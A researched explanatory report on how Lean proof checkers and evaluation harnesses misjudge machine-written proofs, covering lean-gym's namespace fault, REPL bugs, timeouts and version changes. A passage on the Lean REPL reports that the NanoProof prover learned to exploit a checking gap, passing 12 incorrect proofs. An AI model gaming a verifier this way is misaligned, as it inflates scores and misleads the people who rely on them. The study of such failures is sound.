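# Unreliable proof checking in AI evaluation and reinforcement learning

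## How does software judge a machine-written proof, and what counts as a misjudgement?

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find mathematical proofs. Large language models now do much of this work, but the proofs they write as text can look right and be wrong. Developers therefore often have the model write in a formal language, so that another program can check every step. The usual choice is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for stating theorems and for writing and checking proofs. Developers count the proofs that pass this check to score a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, and they train models by rewarding the attempts that pass.

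The checker is the program that accepts or rejects a proof. The harness is the surrounding software that extracts the model's output, sets up the context, runs the check and turns the result into a score or a reward. An error in either can make a correct proof fail or a faulty one pass.

### A proof in Lean

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof. This one, adapted from the textbook chapter *Using Lean as a Proof Assistant*, states that any proposition P implies itself:

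```lean
theorem easy (P : Prop) : P → P := by
  intro h
  apply h
```

The first line, up to the `:=`, is the statement. The two indented lines are tactics, commands that each carry out one step of the proof. Between tactics, Lean keeps a proof state, which lists the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. Here the only goal at the start is P → P. The tactic `intro h` assumes P, names that assumption h, and leaves the goal P. Then `apply h` proves that goal using the assumption, and the proof is complete because no goals remain. Other tactics split a goal in two (to prove "p and q", prove p and then prove q) or carry out many smaller steps at once, such as `simp`, which simplifies a goal using known facts. Most real proofs also cite results from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

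The tactics are instructions for building a proof. The proof is a term, an expression in Lean's core language, and for `easy` it is a function that takes a proof of P and returns it. Lean produces the term in a stage that the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* calls elaboration. Elaboration runs the tactics, fills in whatever the author left implicit and works out which definition a short name refers to. The kernel, a small program, then checks whether the term has the type that the statement specifies. The elaborator is large and users can extend it, so it may well contain bugs, but a bug that produces a bad term should do no harm, because the kernel will reject the term.

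Each command in a Lean file changes the state in which Lean processes the next one. It may add a definition or a notation, or let later lines use short forms of some names. The same tactic can therefore succeed in one file and fail in another.

Lean also accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so a file still compiles if `sorry` replaces `apply h`. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder that closes the goal and triggers a warning. It uses an axiom (a statement that Lean takes as given) called `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through other theorems it cites. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three axioms are harmless: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof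 of the theorem or of something it depends on is unfinished.

### From the model's text to a verdict

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) describes a working harness in detail. A model's answer typically mixes commentary with Lean code, so the harness must first extract the code. It could not extract any from 217 of the 24,576 attempts sampled from a training run.

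Harnesses differ in how much of the Lean file the model writes. Some take only the proof from the model and paste it below the official statement and import lines. The one that Milikic and colleagues used to collect their test data takes a whole program and requires its import lines to match the benchmark's. Before running Lean, it also rejects any program that exceeds 262,144 characters, declares no theorem, or contains one of six forbidden words (including `sorry`, `axiom` and `unsafe`) outside comments and text strings.

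Lean then runs with limits on computation and clock time. The time limit was 180 seconds per command when the team collected test data and 60 seconds per proof during training. Any such limit will cut off some valid proofs. Of the 24,576 training attempts, 870 ran out of time. When the team reran those with 600 seconds each, 797 finished, and 463 of them were valid. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) compared tighter limits of 5 to 30 seconds, and the 5-second limit gave the worst training results because even fairly simple proofs often needed longer.

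If Lean finishes, the harness reads its messages and counts any error as a failure. The cause of an error can be subtle. One competition problem in the data of Milikic and colleagues gives the equation 3/2/3 = x/10 for a real number x and asks for a proof that x = 5. A model first proved, as a helper fact, that 3/2/3 = 1/2, and then tried to substitute this into the equation. Lean reported that it could not find the expression to replace. The step is fine on paper, but the model had not said what kind of numbers the helper fact was about, so Lean's elaborator defaulted to natural numbers, for which division rounds down. The helper fact was true, since both sides are zero, but it did not apply to the real numbers in the equation. The rejection was correct because the submitted text was not a valid proof, even though the idea behind it works.

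A file can compile without errors and still prove a different, easier theorem, so the harness compares the statement Lean compiled with the one it expected. Milikic and colleagues compare the two in printed form, and they note that their harness can therefore reject a proof whose author merely renamed a variable in the statement. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) write in *AXLE* that "compilation is not verification". AXLE is a proof-checking service from the company Axiom Math, and its strict mode rejects a file that contains `sorry`, relies on an axiom beyond the usual three, alters the statement, or uses declarations marked `unsafe`, which can bypass the kernel.

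### Whole proofs and single tactics

All of this concerns a model that writes a complete proof and submits it once. Other systems build the proof one tactic at a time, so their harness has to be an environment the model can interact with during the search. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) provides one with two operations. The first takes a theorem and returns its initial proof state. The second takes a state and a tactic and returns the next state, or an error state if the tactic does not apply or runs out of time. An error state can lead only to further errors. A model proposes several tactics for each state, and a search program expands the most promising branches until one has no goals left. LeanDojo's own prover had ten minutes per theorem.

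Seeing the proof state after every step helps a model use powerful tactics. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (2025), a step-by-step prover solved part of one competition problem with a single `simp` where a whole-proof model had written more than 2,000 lines.

Checking a proof tactic by tactic requires a more complicated harness. It has to start Lean in the middle of a file with the right definitions and short names in force, and it has to store many proof states and return to them. If it wrongly rejects a tactic, it rules out every proof that continues from that step. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier environment rejected 21.1% of correct human-written proofs because of the way it set up this context. Environments can also accept invalid proofs. Many use the Lean REPL, a program that lets other software send code or tactics to Lean and read back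 the result, and *NanoProof* (2026) reports invalid proofs that the REPL accepted.

Their remedy is to write each finished proof to a standalone Lean file and check it again. The company Harmonic does the same with its prover in *Aristotle* (2025), running Lean on the complete file to look for kernel errors and see which axioms the proof uses. This recheck catches faulty proofs that the search accepted, but it can't recover a correct proof that the search never completed because the environment rejected one of its steps.

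### How much the kernel covers

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces a Lean benchmark result through five stages: a problem in ordinary language, its translation into Lean, the model's attempt, the kernel's check, and the reported score. The kernel checks every proof, but it gives mathematical certainty only at the fourth stage. The paper therefore calls the common description of Lean benchmarks as self-verifying incomplete.

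The kernel cannot prevent rejections that happen before it runs, such as when the harness fails to extract the code, elaboration times out, or a tactic fails because a short name refers to the wrong definition. It also cannot prevent every false pass. If a proof contains `sorry`, the kernel correctly confirms that the theorem follows from `sorryAx`, and a harness that looks only for errors records a success.

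Strict checkers can give different verdicts on a proof for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Xin and colleagues ran AXLE and another strict checker, SafeVerify, on 1,000 requests from real use, and both returned a verdict on 999. The verdicts differed on seven, all of which SafeVerify rejected. In each case the author had put private helper results inside a named section of the file. Lean includes the file's name in such helpers' internal names, so SafeVerify reported the helpers as missing when it compared two compiled files. The theorem itself matched in both files every time.

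### False rejections and false acceptances

A false rejection is a correct output that the harness judges wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong output that it judges correct. Statisticians would say false negative and false positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 1,000 attempts and somebody with perfect knowledge sorts them afterwards:

| | Harness accepts | Harness rejects | Total |
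|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 340 | 60 (false rejections) | 400 |
| Faulty proof | 12 (false acceptances) | 588 | 600 |

The false-rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that the harness rejects, here 60 out of 400, or 15%. The false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty proofs that it accepts, here 12 out of 600, or 2%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, defines the two rates the same way, as probabilities conditional on whether the output is really correct.

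The false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty proofs that the harness accepts, which is easy to confuse with the share of accepted proofs that are faulty. In the table, the first is 2% and the second is 12 out of 352, or about 3.4%. The second also depends on how good the model is. If a weaker model produces only 100 correct proofs in 1,000 attempts, and the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates stay the same, the harness accepts 85 correct proofs and 18 faulty ones, so more than a sixth of the proofs it accepts are faulty.

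Nobody has perfect knowledge of which proofs are correct, so a measured error rate is always relative to some reference. Milikic and colleagues trained language models to predict Lean's verdicts, as a faster substitute for Lean itself. On 23,489 training attempts, their combined predictor rejected 14.9% of the proofs Lean had accepted and accepted 11.6% of those Lean had rejected. These figures assume that the Lean harness was always right. If the harness had wrongly rejected a proof, a predictor that accepted it would have been counted as mistaken.

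### Correct by which standard?

Before counting errors, an evaluator must also decide whether to ask if the proof establishes the formal statement (the text in Lean) or if the formal statement says what the original problem meant. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's manual, notes that Lean can settle whether a statement has a proof, but not whether it is the statement its author intended.

The same verdict can be right by one standard and wrong by the other. If a translator leaves out a condition and the theorem becomes trivial, accepting a short proof of it is correct by the formal standard but wrong for anyone who wanted the original problem solved. If a translator turns "for all positive integers" into "for all natural numbers", the formal statement may fail at zero. If it does, the harness rejects every attempt, which is correct by the formal standard even when the model has a good solution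 to the original problem. Gupta and Joshi make a similar observation about graders that compare only final answers. Whether a right answer from flawed reasoning counts as correct depends on what the designer set out to reward.

### One verdict as score and as reward

The most common benchmark score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes. Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number n, count the c attempts that pass, and compute for each problem

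pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. With ten attempts of which two pass, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The score is the average over all problems. It can rise steeply with k: the code-writing model of Chen and colleagues solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. What counts as one attempt varies, too. For LeanDojo's prover, pass@1 allows a whole ten-minute search. And c is a count of verdicts, so any misjudgement goes straight into the formula.

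Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same verdicts to train a model. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible answer to a problem, and sampling from it produces attempts. The harness gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the training program adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. In a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each problem. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets a value of about +1.7 and each fail about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards the passing attempts and away from the failing ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero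 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Milikic and colleagues trained a prover this way, with eight attempts at each of 128 problems per step. After one pass through the training problems, its pass@1 on the 488 competition problems of the miniF2F benchmark rose from 53.8% to 62.4%, while its pass@32 fell from 72.8% to 71.3%. Lean determined both the rewards and these scores, but it had 60 seconds to check each proof in training and 180 in the final test. A correct proof that takes Lean 90 seconds to check would have received no reward in training but counted as a success in the final test.

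## Why did one Lean environment reject a fifth of correct human proofs?

OpenAI's lean-gym, an environment released in 2021 for Lean 3, rejected 21.1% of correct human proofs. Lean 4 has since replaced Lean 3 and is not compatible with it. The main fault was a small error in how lean-gym set up the context of a proof. This changed what some short names meant, so a tactic that worked in the original file could fail. It is much less clear how far this distorted OpenAI's results.

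### What OpenAI used lean-gym for

Polu, Han and colleagues built lean-gym so that the program searching for proofs could run outside Lean (*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, 2022). In an earlier system the search ran inside Lean, which made it hard to change and to spread over many machines. lean-gym reads commands and writes replies as text, so a search program in any programming language can use it. The team ran thousands of searches in parallel this way.

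lean-gym offers the same two operations as LeanDojo, one to start a proof and one to apply a tactic. Polu and colleagues considered this "virtually equivalent" to opening the theorem in a Lean editor, deleting its proof and writing a new one.

Lean-gym was used for expert iteration, which alternates proof search with training. In each round, a model with 774 million parameters searched for proofs of about 25,000 Mathlib theorems. A search could expand up to 512 proof states, with eight tactics sampled for each. Tactics from successful searches were added to a collection of tactics from human proofs, and the model was trained on the result. Over eight rounds, pass@1 on held-out Mathlib theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. By the end, more than 90% of the training data came from the model's own searches. Any error in how lean-gym checked proofs could therefore affect both the training data and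 the final scores.

### Opening a namespace and being inside one

A namespace is a shared prefix for related names. The function `buffer.read`, for example, belongs to the namespace `buffer`. It returns the value at a given position in a buffer, which is a sequence of values. Authors rarely want to type the prefix every time, and Lean has two ways to leave it out:

```lean
namespace buffer
-- `read` means buffer.read, even if another `read` exists
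end buffer

open buffer
-- `read` may mean buffer.read or some other `read`
```

Inside the `buffer` namespace, Lean first tries to interpret `read` as `buffer.read`. After `open buffer`, `buffer.read` is just one of the definitions that `read` could refer to. This usually makes no difference, because most short names have only one possible meaning. But when a name has two, a proof that works inside the namespace can fail when the namespace is only opened.

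Yang and colleagues show this with a theorem adapted from Lean's standard library. It says that two functions for reading a buffer, `read` and `read'`, return the same value whenever the position lies within the buffer. The human proof has four tactics:

```lean
cases b,
unfold read,
unfold read',
simp [array.read_eq_read']
```

The tactic `cases b` splits the buffer into its components. The two `unfold` tactics replace `read` and `read'` with their definitions, and `simp` finishes the proof using a known fact about arrays. In the original file, these lines are inside the namespace, so `unfold read` expands `buffer.read`. lean-gym behaved as if the author had written only `open buffer`. The name `read` no longer referred to `buffer.read`, and the proof failed at its second tactic, where Lean reported that it had no equations for unfolding `read`.

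The goal itself was still correct because lean-gym took the theorem's statement from the compiled library, where Lean had already resolved every name. The tactics were new text, so Lean had to resolve their names in the context that lean-gym had set up. A tactic that failed because of that context looked to a search program like any other tactic that does not apply.

The cause lies in lean-gym's interface. According to the instructions in the *lean-gym* repository, the command that starts a search takes a theorem's name and a list of namespaces to open, but it has no setting for the namespace that contains the theorem. Users also had to supply the list of open namespaces themselves. Polu told a user in April 2022 that the software had no good way to infer them from the theorem's name, in Swope's long-running online discussion *Getting started with lean-gym* (2021).

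Users had noticed other differences from ordinary Lean as early as June 2021. Aidan Swope, later a co-author of LeanDojo, found that lean-gym's starting goal for another theorem about buffers didn't match the recorded human proof. lean-gym's goal began with "for all", while the human proof started with the variables already introduced. A single `intros` tactic removed the difference, and Polu replied that the team had seen hardly any evidence that the mismatch hurt their models. Jason Rute, another participant, pointed out that lean-gym handled the rewriting tactic `rw` differently from ordinary Lean. Rute also found that lean-gym accepted `sorry`, and OpenAI added a check against that within a week.

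### Entering known proofs into both tools

Yang and colleagues measured false rejections by giving lean-gym proofs they knew to be correct. They used Lean 3.42.1 and a fixed version of Mathlib because both lean-gym and their own tool, LeanDojo, supported that combination. They then extracted all the tactic-style proofs and entered them into both tools. lean-gym rejected 21.1% of the proofs. LeanDojo rejected 1.4%, all of which lean-gym also rejected.

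LeanDojo therefore accepted about 93% of the proofs that lean-gym had wrongly rejected. Yang and colleagues attribute lean-gym's errors mainly to the confusion over namespaces, but do not say how many of the rejections it caused. Other differences, such as the special handling of `rw`, may have caused some of them.

LeanDojo avoids the namespace problem by using the theorem's original file instead of rebuilding the context. It replaces the human proof with a special tactic and runs Lean on the modified file. Lean processes everything above the theorem as usual, including lines such as `namespace buffer`, so every short name has the meaning it had for the human author when Lean reaches the special tactic. That tactic then receives the search program's tactics and runs them at that point in the file. LeanDojo's *Source code for lean_dojo.interaction.dojo* shows that the Lean 4 version also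 replaces the human proof with an interaction tactic.

This gives each tactic the right context, but 1.4% of the proofs still failed. LeanDojo's *Limitations and Caveats* says only that these errors fall into a few categories and refers readers to a test file for details. Since lean-gym rejected the same proofs, the cause may be something the two tools share. Both run proofs through Lean's programming interface for tactics, and LeanDojo reuses part of lean-gym's code.

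The test covered only proofs written with tactics. Lean also accepts proofs written directly as terms and proofs that mix terms with tactics, but LeanDojo supports neither kind. Because the test used only correct proofs, it could not measure how often a tool accepts faulty ones.

Both percentages also come from Lean 3. LeanDojo gained full support for Lean 4 in August 2023, as Yang announced in *Releasing LeanDojo* (2023), but *Limitations and Caveats* states that the team did not repeat the analysis for Lean 4. The stable version of the same page, LeanDojo's *Limitations*, gives no error rate. Lean 4 still distinguishes between opening a namespace and being inside one, so a new environment could make the same mistake. The Lean 3 figures don't measure how often current tools do so.

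### Did the fault distort OpenAI's scores?

Yang and colleagues write that lean-gym's errors distort the reported performance of provers. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that scores were 21.1% too low, because the test entered human proofs word for word, whereas a model can prove the theorem in any way that works. In the buffer example, `unfold buffer.read` would have removed the ambiguity. A search that samples eight tactics at each of up to 512 states has many chances to find such an alternative.

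Polu and colleagues print one proof in which the model used a longer name. The human proof of a theorem about filters (a concept from topology) cites `map_le_iff_le_comap`, and the model's proof cites the same result as `filter.map_le_iff_le_comap`. But the model's proof also uses short names such as `mem_comap`, and the full name may have been the first version that the search found, so this example doesn't show that the model had learned to avoid the fault.

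The scores are better evidence that the model often got around the fault. With 64 attempts per theorem, the model proved 77.1% of a held-out set of Mathlib theorems in lean-gym. If lean-gym had made 21.1% of those theorems impossible to prove, the highest possible score would have been 78.9%, and the model would have proved almost 98% of the provable theorems. That is hard to believe of a model that, according to its developers, could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. The comparison is rough, because the 21.1% comes from a different set of theorems and a later version of Mathlib. Still, it suggests that many theorems whose human proofs lean-gym rejected could be proved there in another way.

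The fault probably mattered less for the competition problems of miniF2F, on which OpenAI reported its best-known results. The examples in the lean-gym repository start searches on miniF2F problems with plain theorem names and an empty list of namespaces. If the problems are not inside a namespace, the difference between being inside one and opening it could not have affected them directly. The model's pass@1 on the miniF2F test problems rose from 25.9% to 29.6% when the training set also included competition-style exercises and generated inequalities. Most of the training theorems still came from Mathlib, so the fault would have affected those scores mostly through training, if at all.

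To measure the distortion, someone would have to run the same prover in both environments. Yang and colleagues did not do this for the earlier provers. They considered it infeasible because the code and some of the training data were private, and the provers used versions of Mathlib too old for LeanDojo. LeanDojo's own prover reached 26.5% on the miniF2F test, close to the 25.9% of OpenAI's model before expert iteration. But the two systems differ in their models and training data as well as their environments, and Yang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

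Polu and colleagues provide another imperfect comparison. An earlier prover, PACT, had scored 48.4% on held-out Mathlib theorems, and their starting model scored 48.5% in lean-gym with the same search budget. Yang and colleagues list PACT among the provers that used lean-gym, but Polu and colleagues write that PACT's search ran in the older environment inside Lean. The near-identical scores don't establish that lean-gym did no harm. The newer model had more recent training data, which could have hidden a loss, and the older environment may have had the same fault, since lean-gym inherited at least its handling of `rw` from it.

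Few other published results are likely to depend on lean-gym. In Buzzard's *Lean 4 gym* (2024), another online discussion, Rute wrote that as far as they knew, only OpenAI had ever used it. (Individual users did experiment with it, as the questions in Swope's thread show.)

### What the rejections could do to training

Yang and colleagues also write that lean-gym gives unreliable feedback in reinforcement learning. The 21.1% counts whole proofs, and one rejected tactic is enough to make a proof fail, so the error rate per tactic must be lower. If every proof had four tactics and each failed independently, an error rate of just under 6% per tactic would reject 21% of proofs. This is only an illustration, because real failures are not independent. A short name that fails once in a proof will fail again.

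If a false rejection in OpenAI's training loop caused the whole search to fail, the theorem contributed no new examples in that round. The training data would therefore have included fewer theorems whose proofs depend on the affected names, and the model would have learned less about proving them.

False rejections could also do harm even when a search succeeded. The model also learned to estimate how many more tactics a proof state needed, and the search used these estimates to decide which state to expand next. For training, the team treated any state that the search had visited but not proved as infinitely far from a proof, unless another search had proved it. Polu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these states were provable and that the search had not prioritized them. False rejections would have added to these provable but unproved states. In the buffer example, the state after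 `cases b` is three tactics away from a complete proof. If lean-gym rejected `unfold read` and the search proved the theorem by a different route, the training data could label that state as infinitely far from a proof.

lean-gym would reject `unfold read` at that point in the buffer file every time, so repeating the tactic could not help, but a model can learn to avoid such a consistent error. The successful searches contained only tactics that lean-gym had accepted, so training on them would favour full names wherever the short ones failed. The model also saw the theorem's name with each proof state, which Polu and colleagues included as a clue to the definitions and open namespaces available there. The tactics from human proofs encouraged short names instead, because they stayed in the training data in every round with those names intact.

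Polu and colleagues did not report how often their model used full names, or whether it used them more often as training went on. If it did, its proofs would have become slightly longer but no less correct, since full names also work in ordinary Lean.

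## What else makes a checker reject a correct proof?

A correct proof can fail for many reasons besides the namespace fault in lean-gym, including gaps in what a tool supports, changes to Lean and Mathlib, limits on time and memory, and crashes. Some of these make a harness reject the same proof every time. Others depend on conditions such as how busy the machine is, so a proof that fails once may pass on a second run.

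The Lean REPL had a bug that made it reject certain valid proofs every time. The developers introduced this bug when they fixed another one that had let false proofs through.

### How a repair to the Lean REPL caused false rejections

An unfinished Lean proof is a term with holes, and each open goal is a hole that needs a value of the right type. For the theorem `easy`, which states that P implies P, the term starts as a single hole of type P → P. The tactic `intro h` fills it with `fun h => ?_`, a function whose body is a new hole of type P. Then `apply h` fills that hole with `h`, and the finished term is `fun h => h`.

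The REPL can take a whole theorem at once (command mode) or one tactic at a time (tactic mode, which Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4* labels experimental). In command mode, the kernel checks the finished term. In *request for help on the REPL*, an online discussion among the tool's developers, Morrison (2025) confirmed that tactic mode never sent anything to the kernel. Tactic mode reported success once no open goals remained.

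That is not enough, because a hole can drop off the list of goals without anything filling it. Matěj Kripner, one of the two developers of NanoProof, posted several false proofs that tactic mode accepted, including this one:

```lean
example : 1 = 0 := by
  cases' exists_ne 2 with n h
  simpa [] using h _
```

The first tactic produces a number n and a proof h that n is not 2. In Lean, this means h turns any proof of n = 2 into a contradiction, from which 1 = 0 follows. The last line has an underscore where the proof of n = 2 should be. Lean normally reports an error if it can't fill an underscore, but tactic mode didn't report one here.

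The NanoProof prover learned to exploit such gaps. According to *NanoProof*, the prover found 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F validation problems that passed in tactic mode.

In April 2025 the developers merged an update by Auguste Poiroux that checks the whole proof term after each tactic. A few hours later, Poiroux reported that the new check was rejecting a large class of valid proofs. A second update fixed many of these cases, but not proofs that split into branches.

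Suppose a prover wants to establish x > 0 as a helper fact and then use it. In tactic mode it would usually send `have h : x > 0 := by sorry`. The `sorry` tells the REPL to set up a separate proof state for the helper fact, so that the prover can work on the two parts independently. The term now has this form:

```lean
(fun h => ?main) ?side
```

Here `?side` stands for the proof of x > 0, and `?main` for the proof of the original goal, which may use h. The REPL does not pass results from one branch to the other. When the prover finishes the main branch, that branch's term still contains `sorry` in place of `?side`. When it finishes the helper fact, the term in that branch still has a hole at `?main`. Neither term is ever complete, so the REPL never reports the proof as complete, even though the two parts together form a valid proof.

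Kripner suggested ignoring the `sorry`. Poiroux preferred to keep the check, because it is safer for a verifier to reject a valid proof than to accept an invalid one. Poiroux's workaround was to prove the helper fact first and then send the `have` tactic again with the proof included. This works, but the prover can't continue with the main goal until it has proved the helper fact.

Kripner and Milan Straka, the developers of NanoProof, solved the problem in LeanTree, their interface to the REPL. After each tactic, LeanTree checks only the pieces that tactic added. If each piece has the type its hole requires, the assembled term has the right type too, so LeanTree can check a branch without information about the other. This is also faster. If a proof has n steps and each adds a piece of similar size, checking the whole term after every step means checking 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 pieces.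 For 30 steps that is 465 pieces, whereas LeanTree checks 30.

However, branches are not always independent. When a proof of 2 ≤ 5 goes through an intermediate number, Lean creates the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m is the number still to be chosen. If the two branches choose different numbers, their proofs can't be combined. *Pantograph* (2024) describes a Lean interface that tracks such links between goals, and LeanTree keeps linked goals in the same branch.

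Nobody has published a count of the valid proofs that the April 2025 update rejected. The number would depend on how a prover uses the tool, since a prover that never splits its proofs, or that submits them whole in command mode, would be unaffected.

### Proof styles that a tool cannot handle

Some tools reject valid steps because they don't support the way those steps are written. Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues (2025), in *Kimina Lean Server*, note that the REPL's tactic mode has no native support for `have` and `let` steps that run over several lines. It also has no native support for `calc`, which proves a result through a chain of equations or inequalities, or `conv`, which rewrites one chosen part of an expression. All of these are ordinary Lean, and Pantograph supports them. If a prover learned these forms from human proofs, the steps that use them would fail every time in a tool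 that doesn't support them.

The 9.53% failure rate in *NanoProof* measures how often converted proofs could not be verified, not how often Lean rejects correct proofs. To produce training data, LeanTree converts human proofs from Mathlib into trees of small steps. For example, it turns a `calc` chain into a series of `have` steps and splits up long tactics. Tactics that act on several goals at once or change the order of the goals are hard to fit into a tree. LeanTree then runs each tree in Lean to confirm that it still works, and it could not confirm this for 9.53% of Mathlib's tactic proofs. The original proofs are valid, and Lean accepts them.

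### Changes to Lean and Mathlib

A proof that works in one version of Lean can fail in a later one. Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 attempts by one prover under both Lean 4.9 and Lean 4.15. The verdict changed for 259 of them, about 1%, and 247 of those went from valid to invalid. Only about a third of this prover's attempts in their benchmark were valid, so roughly 3% of its valid proofs stopped working.

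These rejections are correct for Lean 4.15, because the 247 texts are not valid proofs in that version, but they are misleading for someone who wants to know whether the model can prove the theorem. The choice of version can also favour one prover over another. Goedel-Prover-V2, for example, uses Lean 4.9, but Milikic and colleagues checked its proofs with 4.15 so that they could use the same checker for every prover in their benchmark.

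Changes to Mathlib seem to cause more trouble than changes to Lean itself, according to people who worked on NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection of about 100,000 formal problem statements. The collection stayed on Lean 4.15 while Lean and Mathlib moved on. In *Discussion of NuminaMath-LEAN* (Bailey, 2025), one contributor said that proofs using `Complex.abs`, the absolute value of a complex number, were the hardest to update. When Mathlib's maintainers rename a result, they usually keep the old name working for some months before removing it, so a proof may survive several updates before it breaks. Bailey tried random proofs from the collection in a current version of Lean and found that most still compiled.

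A checker can also reject a correct proof because a definition in the problem has changed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a benchmark problem about perfect sets (closed sets without isolated points). The original version spelled out the definition because Mathlib had none, and a later version uses the one Mathlib has since added. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as the same, but in Lean a proof for one version won't work for the other unless it also shows that the definitions are equivalent.

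*NanoProof* reports training a prover on 96,967 statements from NuminaMath-LEAN after excluding 5,529 (5.4% of the total) that were incompatible with Lean 4.27. The 5.4% is a share of problem statements, not a rate of rejected proofs. The prover never attempted the excluded problems, so the checker had no proofs to reject, and the incompatibility only made the training set smaller.

### Finding and matching the text of a proof

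A harness may miss a correct proof if an unexpected format keeps it from finding the code in the model's output. Milikic and colleagues' harness extracted nothing from 0.88% of training attempts. They did not report how many of those attempts contained correct proofs, and some may have contained no proof, so 0.88% is not a false-rejection rate.

Searching the text for forbidden words can also make a checker reject a correct proof. A simple search for `sorry` would reject a finished proof with the comment "sorry for the long argument". *Isabelle Pool Server* (Ren and Li, 2026) describes a checking service for Isabelle, another proof assistant, that avoids this by looking for `sorry` only among the commands Isabelle has recognized.

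Matching errors can affect a larger share of correct proofs than the overall agreement between checkers suggests. Xin and colleagues compared SafeVerify with AXLE on 999 requests, and SafeVerify's problem with private helpers affected only seven. But both tools rejected most of the proofs. AXLE accepted only 58, and SafeVerify rejected seven of those. Comparator, a third strict checker, accepted all seven. If those seven proofs were correct, SafeVerify's false-rejection rate was about 12%, although the two tools agreed on more than 99% of requests. The sample of accepted proofs is small, and the rate would be lower for provers that rarely put private helpers inside a namespace.

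### Limits on time and memory

Developers limit checking time because one looping tactic can otherwise block a machine indefinitely. Ren and Li found limits ranging from 2 seconds in one prover to 300 seconds in another. Short limits also speed up training. In experiments by Milikic and colleagues, lowering the limit from 60 to 13 seconds per proof cut the time to score a batch of 1,024 proofs from about 420 seconds to about 90. The rest of each training step took about 630 seconds.

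Their recheck of timed-out proofs allows an estimate of the false-rejection rate. Lean had accepted 63.9% of the 23,489 attempts that received a verdict, or about 15,010. The recheck accepted 463 more, so the 60-second limit had rejected about 3.0% of the valid proofs (463 of 15,473). If the 73 attempts that still didn't finish were all valid, the rate would be 3.4%.

The number of timeouts can overstate how many correct proofs a checker rejects. In the comparison by Xin and colleagues, Comparator ran out of time on 62 of 1,000 requests, even with ten minutes for each. But the published counts imply that AXLE had accepted at most one of the 62, so nearly all of them were probably faulty proofs that Comparator would have rejected anyway.

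A harness can also reject a correct proof by recording a timeout as a failure. Milikic and colleagues left timeouts out of the data they used to train and test their predictors, so a slow proof did not count as a wrong one. However, their reinforcement learning settings include a small penalty for timeouts. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training system for models that write programs together with proofs that they work. The system allows 30 or 90 seconds per check, depending on the language, and reports a timeout to the model as a failure to verify. The model could therefore abandon a correct program because it was slow to check.

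Besides a time limit, Milikic and colleagues set a limit of 800,000 heartbeats, a unit based on how much memory Lean allocates. A proof that exceeds the heartbeat limit will do so on both fast and slow machines, but a proof that needs slightly less than the permitted time may pass on one run and fail on another.

Memory can run out because of an earlier attempt. Ren and Li ran tactics that rewrite an expression forever on their Isabelle service. The service stopped each one on time and restored the proof text, but the Isabelle process kept the memory it had used, typically 7 GB after a 120-second loop. If the operator limits the memory of each process, the next proof may hit the limit even if it needs little memory. The service reports this as an out-of-memory error, so a harness can distinguish it from a faulty proof and retry the proof.

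### Busy machines and crashes

Checking many proofs at once slows each check. Xin and colleagues ran AXLE on a machine with eight processor cores and gave it the same 5,000 proofs at different levels of load. Going from eight simultaneous checks to 16 raised the median time from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds. The slowest tenth of the checks took at least 6.0 seconds under the lighter load and at least 11.4 under the heavier one. The totals of passes, failures and timeouts stayed the same, because each proof had a 150-second limit. With a 10-second limit, more than a tenth of the checks would have timed out under the heavier load, compared with less than a tenth under the lighter one.

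A checker can also reject a correct proof because its time limit includes startup. Loading Mathlib takes several seconds, and services such as AXLE and Kimina Lean Server keep it in memory between checks. When Xin and colleagues restarted Lean for each proof, the median time was 5.14 seconds. A 5-second limit that included loading would have rejected more than half of the proofs on that machine, most of them valid. Startup can take much longer on a busy machine. In Ren and Li's tests, starting an Isabelle session took 6 seconds on an idle machine and typically 156 seconds when 32 started together.

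Crashes are rarer than timeouts in the available figures. According to the instructions for *lean-gym*, crashes happen at most about 0.01% of the time. Milikic and colleagues collected 81,660 attempts from public provers, of which 507 ended without a verdict. Timeouts accounted for 418 of these, and the other 89 failures were about 0.1% of all attempts. A crash can affect more than one proof if several share a process. AXLE therefore runs each request in its own process, and it automatically retries requests that fail because of a crash or a network error. Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* likewise requires that the service be able to recover from any error an invalid tactic causes.

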